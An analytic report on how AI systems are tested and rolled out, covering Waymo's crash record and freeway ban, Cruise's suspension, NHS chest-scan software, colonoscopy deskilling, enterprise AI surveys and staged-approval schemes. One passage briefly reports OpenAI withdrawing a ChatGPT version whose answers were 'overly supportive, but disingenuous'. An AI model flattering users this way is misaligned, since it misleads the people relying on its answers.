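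The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count, because Waymo has to report tiny bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, including the doubtful ones. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's rate well above the human one. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308, nearly half, which is unlikely.

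The choice of comparison group also changes the estimated reduction in crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, which comes from a wider urban area and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes or busy streets. Waymo's comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the figures from Teoh and colleagues imply 76% fewer. For crashes of all severities, they found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though this is based on two Waymo crashes.

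The earliest evidence was much weaker. Waymo (2023) reported two crashes serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues later found, human drivers would average about four such crashes over that distance, and would have two or fewer 23% of the time by chance. The result favored the driverless cars but was not enough to show that they were safer.

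The same problem still applies to fatal crashes. Human drivers in the study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle separately. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about one, so we can conclude very little from the absence of any in Waymo's data up to 2024. Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate would produce about six. Even if Waymo's cars were no better than human drivers, there would be a 15% chance of three or fewer.

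Another objection is that a taxi with nobody inside exposes fewer people to injury, which lowers the injury rate (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the result.

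It does not address the separate concern that empty taxis add traffic. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, and that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. A person who replaces one mile in her own car with a mile in a Waymo therefore causes almost two miles of driving. At the crash rates in the outside study, that switch would reduce crashes by a little under 40%, rather than 68%. Replacing a human-driven taxi would reduce crashes by more, because those taxis also travel empty between fares.

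The comparison also includes human drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. This is the right standard for judging whether Waymo makes a city's roads safer. But a careful, sober driver deciding whether to ride in a Waymo would want to compare it with drivers like herself, and the available mileage data do not separate them out.

### Closed lanes

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' crashes in the study happened. In 2026, Waymo's most visible trouble was on freeways.

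SFist (2026) reports that in May Waymo suspended freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami to improve how its cars handled construction zones. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after some had driven past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) counts this as Waymo's fourth safety recall in 28 months.

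The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, near San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

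Waymo issued a further recall over robotaxis entering closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 such cases and says the company had no final fix in late November. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871 vehicles instead of 4,488, and also describes a second recall, for intersections where a person is directing traffic.

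Nobody could have predicted this from the crash record, even if it had covered freeways. Waymo says the incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would omit them, and the miles a car drives among road workers it happens to miss would count as safe. To catch such a failure before somebody is hurt, a company or regulator has to count near misses and broken rules as well as crashes.

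Waymo's cars faced new conditions as the company expanded to more cities. It had to recall cars in May because they drove into flooded areas, and it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather. Dry roads are an example of what Cartwright calls supporting factors, since they had helped the cars succeed elsewhere. Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow, so the figures provide little evidence of how the cars would perform in a northern winter.

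Waymo's software also keeps changing, and the 271.3 million miles combine many releases. Waymo correctly says that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data on each one. But passengers ride in the newest release, and a fault introduced last month would hardly change the average across all releases. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One crash is not enough to estimate a rate, but the investigation may find a fault that is hard to see in the average.

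### Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors owned, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and then dragged her, probably adding to her injuries.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car. Techyes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023) quotes the finding that Cruise's vehicles "are not safe for public operation". The DMV also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The agency said Cruise's staff first showed officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown them the whole video.

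The car moved with a person underneath it. Developers can fix a fault like that with new software and test the fix. An operator that does not fully report a crash is a harder problem, because the regulator needs the company's recordings to learn what went wrong and whether the repair works. This may help explain why the DMV took all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023 but in 2026 banned Waymo only from freeways.

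Outsiders could not have predicted the difference between Cruise and Waymo from crash rates, because Cruise did not publish the mileage that Teoh and colleagues needed to calculate its rate. They judged that Cruise's cars were, or may have been, the main cause of 22% of its 41 driverless crashes, compared with 16% of Waymo's 64. With so few crashes, that gap could easily be due to chance. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 and never built up a record like Waymo's.

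### How long each stage took

| | Eye screening | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests | 2008, on stored photographs | By 2014, on California's roads |
| Opened to the public | 2018, after a trial with 900 patients | 2020, in Phoenix |
| Larger scale | 2021, national reimbursement in the US | 2024, about 50 million driverless miles in total |
| Position in 2026 | More than 1,000 American clinics, by the maker's count | 271.3 million miles by June, then a freeway ban in November |

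Getting from Abràmoff's early accuracy test to an authorised product took ten years, and getting national payment took another three. Waymo needed at least six years of road testing before it carried passengers from the public without a driver, and four more to accumulate the miles in the outside study. Teoh and colleagues published their results a year and a half after their data ended, partly because they had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

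In both cases, the earlier tests predicted performance fairly well on the cases they included. Google's software could read clear photographs in Thailand, and Waymo's crash rate on city streets stayed low as its mileage grew. The problems arose with unreadable photographs and freeways, which the tests had left out. These exclusions were sensible, because a grader cannot mark a blurred image and Waymo had few freeway miles to analyse. A buyer can find such gaps before signing a contract by reading the list of exclusions and asking how often those cases occur in their own work.

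The order of the stages differed because of who bears the risk of a test. Researchers can run a new algorithm on 25,000 old photographs without affecting any patient, so most of the evaluation came before eye screening opened to the public. Simulations and closed tracks can rule out a bad car, but researchers can measure a car's crash rate only in traffic, so most of the evaluation of taxis came after they opened to the public. That makes the power to stop the taxis more important, and California's DMV used it twice.

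The public now has better information about the taxis' failures than about the screening software's. Waymo must report its crashes to a federal agency, and crashes are hard to miss. When the screening software wrongly clears a patient, neither she nor the clinic knows about the error. Cleared patients are supposed to be tested again in 12 months, which may catch the disease if they come back. An insurer that pays for the screening could learn the miss rate much sooner by having specialists reread a random sample of cleared patients' eye photographs every year.

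## Whether organisations can keep it working

An insurer that wants specialists to reread a sample of eye photographs every year needs the right to open the records, money for the specialists' time, and someone with the authority to suspend the software if it misses disease in too many patients. It may lack all three even if the software is accurate. Any organisation that takes an AI system from a successful trial into routine use has to secure similar access, funding and authority for itself, and maintain them after the trial's budget and staff have gone.

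### What the organisation has to supply

In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) sort these needs into five kinds. They work at the Philippine Department of Education's centre for AI research and drew up the list after two AI projects in a large national school system produced workable models but then stalled. The table applies the list to the benefits office.

| Kind of readiness | What the benefits office would need |
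|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Someone with authority to approve, limit or stop the agent, trained clerks, and a start date that avoids the busiest weeks |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Access to complete case files and to letters from every kind of claimant, with rules on how long to keep them |
| Human oversight capacity | Clerks who are qualified to overrule the agent and have time to do it, and somewhere to send difficult cases |
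| Fiscal sustainability | Money for running costs, repairs and retesting once the trial budget ends |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for giving the agent claimants' data, and a way for claimants to challenge a decision |

The five depend on one another. The office can't build a fair test set until it has the legal right to use claimants' letters, and the rules on who may see those letters determine which clerks can check the drafts. Legara and colleagues do not combine the five into a score, because two cases cannot show how much each should count. Some gaps, such as doubt about whether the office may share the data, should stop a project. Others, such as too few trained clerks, may only limit it to a small pilot.

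The first of the two school projects estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team had an early model within two months, using data from one school visit. Collecting photographs from more schools took over six months longer, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at several sites and fit around the school calendar. About a dozen schools have now used the system.

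The second project analyses recordings of pupils reading aloud for signs that they may struggle to learn. Its team had to drop an earlier idea because the data were not available. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, safeguards against labelling children, somewhere to refer them, and a plan for continuing if the leadership changed. The system is still in a limited pilot.

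Legara and colleagues conclude that both projects stalled for institutional rather than technical reasons, but this is only half right for the photographs. Slow approvals left the team with training pictures from too narrow a range of schools. A model trained on such pictures may measure children badly elsewhere, and the team held the system back because it lacked evidence about how this one would perform. The paper reports no accuracy figures for either system, so readers cannot judge how good they were. Because the list comes from these two projects, they can't be used to test whether it predicts failure.

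The eye-screening program IDx-DR has lasted since 2018 with several of these supports in place, including national payment and a maker that pays for new studies. Cruise had the money and the staff but lost its permits.

### Why pilots do not spread

Health researchers studied this problem before generative AI existed. In *Beyond Adoption*, Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) followed six technology programmes for up to three years in more than 20 British organisations. Most of the technologies were simple, such as video calls, alarm pendants and GPS trackers for people with dementia-like conditions who wander. Even so, when one care organisation considered 11 people eligible for a tracker, seven agreed to have one and only three kept using it.

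The NASSS framework (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) covers seven areas: the illness, the technology, its value, the people who have to use it, the organisation, the wider setting of policy and law, and how all of these adapt to one another over time. The researchers who developed it rated the difficulties in each area as simple, complicated or complex. A complicated difficulty has many interacting parts, and a complex one is also unpredictable and cannot be solved piece by piece. Programmes with complicated difficulties were hard but not impossible to establish. Those with complex difficulties in several of the seven areas rarely, if ever, became routine.

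Video appointments make the best comparison because clinics with much the same technology differed in whether they kept using them. In one hospital trust, the services for young adults with diabetes and for cancer surgery came to hold about 20% of their follow-up appointments by video. The service for pregnant women with diabetes gave up video. Its patients typically saw several clinicians from different departments and carried their own paper notes, which a doctor on a video call did not have. A community heart failure service put video on hold because its nurses wanted to check heart rhythms and swollen legs. The calls that went ahead appeared safe, and patients and staff liked them. A trial of the calls alone would have produced similarly encouraging results for all four services.

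Greenhalgh and colleagues hope managers will use the framework to predict which programmes will fail. Predicting failure is harder than explaining it, since a researcher who knows a programme collapsed may see more complexity in it. A fair test would have people rate many programmes before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Chest scans in English hospitals

Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, used the same framework to study a much larger programme. In 2023, NHS England gave £21 million to 12 regional networks, covering 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, to buy AI for reading chest X-rays and CT scans. (A CT scan combines many X-rays into a detailed picture.)

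The networks had expected to sign contracts by November 2023. The three that the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. Hospitals were supposed to start using the software in December 2023, but the first did not start until May 2024. By November 2024 it was running in 24 trusts. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, it was running in 43, and more than a third of the trusts were still not using it.

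Suppliers had to meet national requirements on safety and data protection before they could bid, so most of the delay had other causes. Trusts stored their images in different systems and used their own forms for data protection and patient safety, so staff had to repeat the technical work and the approvals at each trust. Some approval committees seldom met. Losing suppliers disputed the contract awards, sometimes with legal challenges. Seven networks had trouble producing the figures needed to judge later whether the software had helped, because staff had to gather them from separate databases.

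Ordinary management sped things up. Trusts with a dedicated project manager made better progress, and one trust got faster approval because its safety officer came to a project meeting and went through the hazards there.

Two of the 12 networks did not take part in the study, and one of those was having extensive difficulties, so results across all 12 may be a little worse than the study found. The programme's lateness does not mean it failed, though. It reached 43 trusts in about two years, which is quick compared with the ten years between an early test of eye-screening software and its authorisation. Ramsay and colleagues could not study whether patients benefited because of the delays.

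A separate trial gives reason to doubt one of the software's main uses, moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) switched this function on or off at random from day to day in five NHS trusts and analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff.

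| Median time from X-ray | Queue-jumping off | Queue-jumping on |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

The two-day difference in diagnosis could easily be due to chance. The software saved 13 hours, about 1% of a 46-day wait, so the trial could not have detected the effect even if patients had been diagnosed a full 13 hours sooner. Most of the waiting came after the X-ray report. Patients whose report led to a referral for a CT scan waited six or seven days for it, although NHS guidance calls for a scan within 72 hours.

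Some of the same researchers had earlier tried a different change, in which radiographers read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to leave out the queue-jumping function. They also suggest that the hospitals in the new trial lacked the capacity to act on faster reports, though they admit the earlier change worked under similar constraints.

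The software may be more useful for catching what radiologists miss. Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist called normal and the software flagged, and half of those 53 waited 106 days or more for a diagnosis. But somebody has to look into the disagreements between the software and the radiologists, and there were 28,261 of them, more than 500 for each of those 53 patients. Experts checked most of the disagreements and found nothing to act on in 81% of those they checked. A hospital that buys the software without paying for this work gets few of the earlier diagnoses.

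### After the supplier changes the model

A system may change after an organisation has approved it and trained staff to use it. Murphy and Underwood point out in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an article on running machine-learning systems, that a customer who uses a model over the internet often can't tell which version answered. "GPT-4o" at 16:18 may differ from "GPT-4o" at 18:16, because the supplier may have changed the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters in between.

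Ordinary monitoring software can detect that a server has stopped responding, but not that a courteous letter states the wrong payment. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the responding machine-learning practitioners did not monitor their model's performance in use. Large suppliers have trouble too. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that gave answers the company described as "overly supportive, but disingenuous".

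One remedy is to keep a set of old questions and run them again after every change, but a better model may answer differently. In Murphy and Underwood's example, the stored answer to how many legs humans have is "two", and a more careful model replies that most people have two but some have one or none. An automatic comparison counts this as an error. The benefits office would therefore need clerks to mark the new letters. Marking 1,000 letters at five minutes each takes 83 hours. If the agent saves 19 minutes a letter, an office with 400 letters a week recovers that time in less than a week, while one with 20 letters a week needs three months. If the supplier changes the model every quarter, retesting uses up all the time the agent saves the smaller office.

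Some organisations rely on a cheaper measure than expert review. Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed groups that use AI in health, justice and public services, who considered expert review slow and costly but unavoidable. Intelehealth, a non-profit that supports telemedicine doctors, tracks how often doctors edit or override the AI's suggestions. This adds almost no cost, since the doctors have to deal with the suggestions anyway. But it is a rough measure, because clinicians may reject good suggestions. At Penda Health, they often ignored alerts that experts thought were sound.

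*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams keep agents running. It draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in a pilot or in full use, and interviews with 20 teams between April and November 2025. Most teams limited what their agents could do on their own. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Another reports software faults to engineers but cannot change the live system.

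People also did most of the checking. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on monitoring, user feedback and comparing versions in live use. Model upgrades caused problems because teams had fitted their instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, so a newer model could break a working agent. One team was therefore running old models alongside new ones.

Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached a pilot, so nobody knows whether the teams that failed had also limited their agents' autonomy and had people check the work. The study therefore can't show that these practices make agents succeed. The researchers also found many of their participants through their own contacts, and the models were those of 2025. Their results are better evidence of what careful teams did that year than of how common each practice is.

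### When doctors get used to the help

The plans for all these systems rely on people who can catch the AI's mistakes and take over when it fails, but using the systems may make those people worse at both.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

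Before the software arrived, endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the two groups differed. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and included more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall in detection. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and other things may have changed over one winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas,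 the kind that matters most, found per examination hardly changed, but they were too rare for this to be very reassuring.

If the effect is real, it also distorts trials of the software. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials estimated that AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI, in 30% when they use it, and in 22% when they work without it after getting used to it. A trial that switches the software on and off would report a gain of eight points. Compared with detection before AI was introduced, however, detection would be only two points higher with the software and six points lower without it.

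*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, did not find a lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
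|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. After adjustment for the mix of patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after the software was removed, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds.

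The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the software. The studies also used different software and counted different things. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study.

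A hospital can't settle this for itself unless it knows how well its doctors did before it introduced the software. The benefits office also can't tell whether its clerks have forgotten the rules on irregular income if it never recorded how often they applied them correctly unaided.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

The well-known claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report says that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" on $30–40 billion of investment.

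Estrada (2025) restated the claim differently in the business magazine Fortune, reporting that about 5% of pilot programmes achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". A pilot that steadily cut costs would count as a return under the report's wording but as a failure under Estrada's. The report's figure is also for organisations, while Estrada's is for pilots, and a company with ten pilots can have nine failures and still make money from the tenth.

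Of the organisations the report covers, 60% had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into production. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. The figures do not show that 95% of pilots failed, because 80% of the organisations never ran a pilot.

The sample is also weak. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Five per cent of 52 is two or three organisations. People who attend conferences are not a random sample, and even in a random sample of 52, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%.

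The report also estimated that employees at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies have an official subscription (Fortune, 2025). If an employee finishes her reports an hour earlier this way, no formal project records the time saved. But an unofficial chatbot has none of the supports that Legara and colleagues list. A clerk who pastes a claimant's file into her own account has given the data to a company that has no agreement with her office, and nobody will count the chatbot's errors.

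In mid-2025, few organisations could point to a gain in their accounts from generative AI. Only this part of the 95% claim is still credible, and better surveys support it.

### What firms report

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run three of the four surveys, which helps because the banks recruit broad samples of firms, and the American and British teams verify respondents' identities by telephone.

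On average, 69% of the firms used AI. When asked about the past three years, 89% of executives said AI had not affected productivity (defined as sales per employee), and more than 90% said it had not affected how many people they employed.

The 89% of firms that reported no effect includes firms that don't use AI. Of every 100 firms, 69 use AI and 31 don't. If all 31 non-users reported no effect, then so did 58 of the 69 users, or 84%. About one in six firms that use AI would then have reported an effect.

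Sales per employee is also a demanding measure, because an AI tool that lets a clerk finish early doesn't raise it unless the firm gives her other work or employs fewer people. And executives have to judge how much of any change AI caused, which is difficult. The programmers in METR's first trial, for example, believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Organisations that say they use a technology may use it very little. The executives who answered used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite a Norwegian audit in which 75% of hospitals had adopted remote appointments in principle, but fewer than 1% of outpatient appointments in the relevant specialties were remote. Estimates of how many firms use AI also vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey that found 18% of American businesses using it in December 2025, and a survey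 by the consultants McKinsey that found 88% of organisations using it that year.

The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they expect productivity to rise by 1.4% (2.25% in the United States) and employment to fall by 0.7%, while employees expect employment to rise by 0.5%. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 American executives, also found little sign of an overall fall in employment in the near term. Large companies expected to cut staff and small ones to add a few, and routine clerical work was shrinking relative to skilled technical work.

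None of these figures measures how often firms abandon AI projects. A firm that drops five AI tools and keeps one still counts as a user, and a firm that reports no gain may still be content with what it bought. To measure abandonment, researchers would need to track projects from the start and record when each went into use and when it stopped. The central banks already survey the same firms repeatedly, so they could ask for this information.

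### Do institutions set the pace?

There are two ways to interpret these slow gains. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that institutions limit how fast people can adopt AI. On this view, even if capabilities improve quickly, organisations still have to change their procedures, rules and jobs, as factories had to rearrange their machines before they benefited much from electric motors. Others expect more capable systems to remove much of this limit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that companies would be able to take on AI "drop-in remote workers", which would use the same software and messages as any new employee, so companies would have little to reorganise.

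The chest X-ray trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since a more accurate model would not have created more appointments for CT scans. The study of agents is harder to assign to either side. Teams were cautious and limited their agents to a few steps, but they did so because the software was unreliable, and better software might remove that caution. The surveys don't settle the question either, because both institutional limits and weak models would produce small gains. All of the surveys also predate the models of late 2026.

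Hospitals could estimate how much AI would speed up a rollout by logging the reason for each week's delay. In the NHS programme, a capable agent might have filled in each trust's forms, written the code that connected the software to the image archives, and gathered the figures from separate databases. It could not have made a committee meet sooner or settled who is responsible for a missed cancer. Suppose a rollout takes 18 months, and AI can do the paperwork and programming in a tenth of the time. The rollout would shrink to about ten months if that work accounted for nine of the 18, but only to about 15 if it accounted for three.

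Researchers could also go back to the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. If the same teams, with the same staff and procedures, now let newer models take 50 steps instead of ten, the models were the main limit. If the agents make far fewer mistakes but are still limited to ten steps, the organisation is holding them back. A company with many branches could run a stronger test by randomly assigning each branch a better model, a reorganised workflow, both or neither. Large gains from the better model alone would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, while finding that it helped only in the reorganised branches would support them.

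New firms can also avoid this limit, because they have no old procedures to change. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms are more likely to use AI. If these firms take customers from older rivals, AI can spread through an industry even if the older firms don't adapt. This could happen quickly in software or advertising. It is much less likely in a school system or a benefits office, where claimants can't switch to a competitor.

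## Staged testing as a rule, and the case against it

A claimant who can't take her case to another office depends on someone else to stop a bad system. A funder, regulator or employer can do this by setting a gate, a condition the system must meet before wider use. They have to set the condition in advance, because a disappointing result will tempt everyone to lower it.

Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose four phases for bringing AI into hospitals. Before each move to the next phase, a hospital would need acceptance criteria, a clinician and an engineer accountable for the decision, a way to reverse the move, and a list of remaining risks. In the second phase, silent deployment, the software processes real patients' data but nobody acts on its output. Xu and colleagues warn that passing this phase does not by itself justify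 live use. A silent run can show how often the software disagrees with doctors, but not how doctors would respond to its advice. At Penda Health, for example, doctors often ignored the advice they received from AI.

### Four levels for aid projects

Aid organisations use AI for maths tutoring, health helplines and advice to farmers. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which the think tank Center for Global Development drew up with 30 experts, divides the evaluation of these tools into four levels.

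| Level | Question | Who leads | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Engineers | Pass marks, including one for safety, on 30 to 50 sample exchanges, with expert review |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Product managers | Counts of people who use it once and repeatedly, and a test of possible improvements |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | User researchers and behavioural scientists | A measure of behaviour, a short survey, a check outside the app, and a warning sign of harm |
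| 4. Impact | Does it improve health, income or learning? | Economists and other social scientists, ideally independent | A comparison group, one or a few fixed versions, and the costs |

These minimum requirements include a pass mark only at Level 1, where the team building the tool sets it with the people who run the product. They also allow a test of only thirty exchanges. A chatbot could handle all thirty flawlessly and still have a failure rate above 9%, so the test can reveal a poor chatbot but can't show that one is reliable enough to advise on medicines.

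Abrol, Chia and colleagues' *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, an earlier version of the scheme, advises funders to ask for Level 1 results before they demand an impact trial, since an unreliable tool is unlikely to improve anybody's life. It also suggests checking first that people use the tool, since a year-long trial of an app that farmers delete after a week would waste money.

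The non-profit Digital Green tested FarmerChat, its advice service for small farmers, in this way. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, describes the tool's progress through the levels. At Level 1, further training raised its average recall, the share of correct responses it retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one test of crop advice, with much larger gains on some crops than on others. At Level 2, Digital Green removed a lengthy registration form, and completed sign-ups rose by 21%. Farmers also asked 31% more questions when a phone company waived the data charges. Farmers who viewed visual stories spent longer in the app, but they may have been confused rather than interested.

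At Level 3, about 70% of users surveyed in Kenya said they had acted on FarmerChat's advice on their farms. This is a good result only if the advice was sound, and a recall of just over half leaves room for doubt. Only 35% of users are women, and interviews suggest that many women distrust advice in a male-dominated sector.

Digital Green followed the order of the tests with FarmerChat but expanded it before finishing the last one. The app already serves around 1.6 million farmers in six countries, while the randomised trials that Level 4 requires are still running. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, an AI tool that comments on pupils' essays, alongside a randomised trial, and extended it to the whole state only after pupils using it scored higher on national writing tests. A state buying for all its schools can wait until a trial ends, whereas a farmer with a phone can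 install an app at any time.

*Bringing implementation science to AI*, by the poverty research organisation IDinsight, argues that the four levels give too little attention to everyone other than the user. A midwife may use an AI tool perfectly to identify high-risk pregnancies, then refer the women to a hospital that has no room for them. IDinsight therefore wants satisfactory delivery to be required before any Level 4 trial, so that a shortage of beds isn't counted as a failure of the software. This tests the tool more fairly, but it also moves the trial closer to ideal conditions, so a health ministry reading the result needs to know how many of its own hospitals would have met the requirement.

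### Aircraft and driverless cars

For about 70 years, the US Air Force has required new systems to pass one stage of testing before starting the next. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the office in charge of a new system first writes a plan with thresholds and decision points. Developmental testing then checks whether the system is safe to fly and meets the technical specifications in the contract. If it passes, operational testing checks whether typical crews can accomplish a mission with it in conditions close to combat. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

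Passing both clears the system for use. The Air Force then declares initial operating capability when an ordinary unit can use the system effectively, and full operational capability when the unit can also maintain it in all its intended roles. Several years may separate the two. Few of the surveys of companies that "use AI" make any such distinction.

The committee concluded that this division into phases fails for AI. A deployed model is certain to meet conditions that were missing from its training data, and engineers then have to retrain it, so the model in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. The committee wants the Air Force to record what the model encounters in use, retrain it on those cases, and test each new version on both old and new conditions. In 2023 it found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for doing this.

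California can send a driverless car company back to an earlier stage of testing. The state's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. Another agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may charge passengers. To get a deployment permit, a company specifies the roads and conditions its cars can handle and certifies, based on its own tests, that they are safe there. Because so much of the evidence comes from the applicant, the DMV needs the power to reverse a decision. It used that power to send Cruise back to testing with safety drivers and to keep Waymo off the freeways.

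### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah can suspend some of its own rules so that a company can try out AI under supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla Health use AI for 12 months to prescribe acne treatments. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI policy office can grant such permission only if the agency that regulates the industry takes part. Here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Nolla may not offer anything outside its approved proposal, and its terms of service may not exclude its liability for harm. The agreement also states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

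Patients pay $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. They answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their faces. The AI can choose only from approved courses of topical treatment, and cases of severe acne are outside the pilot. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision:

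| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | About 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample every week |

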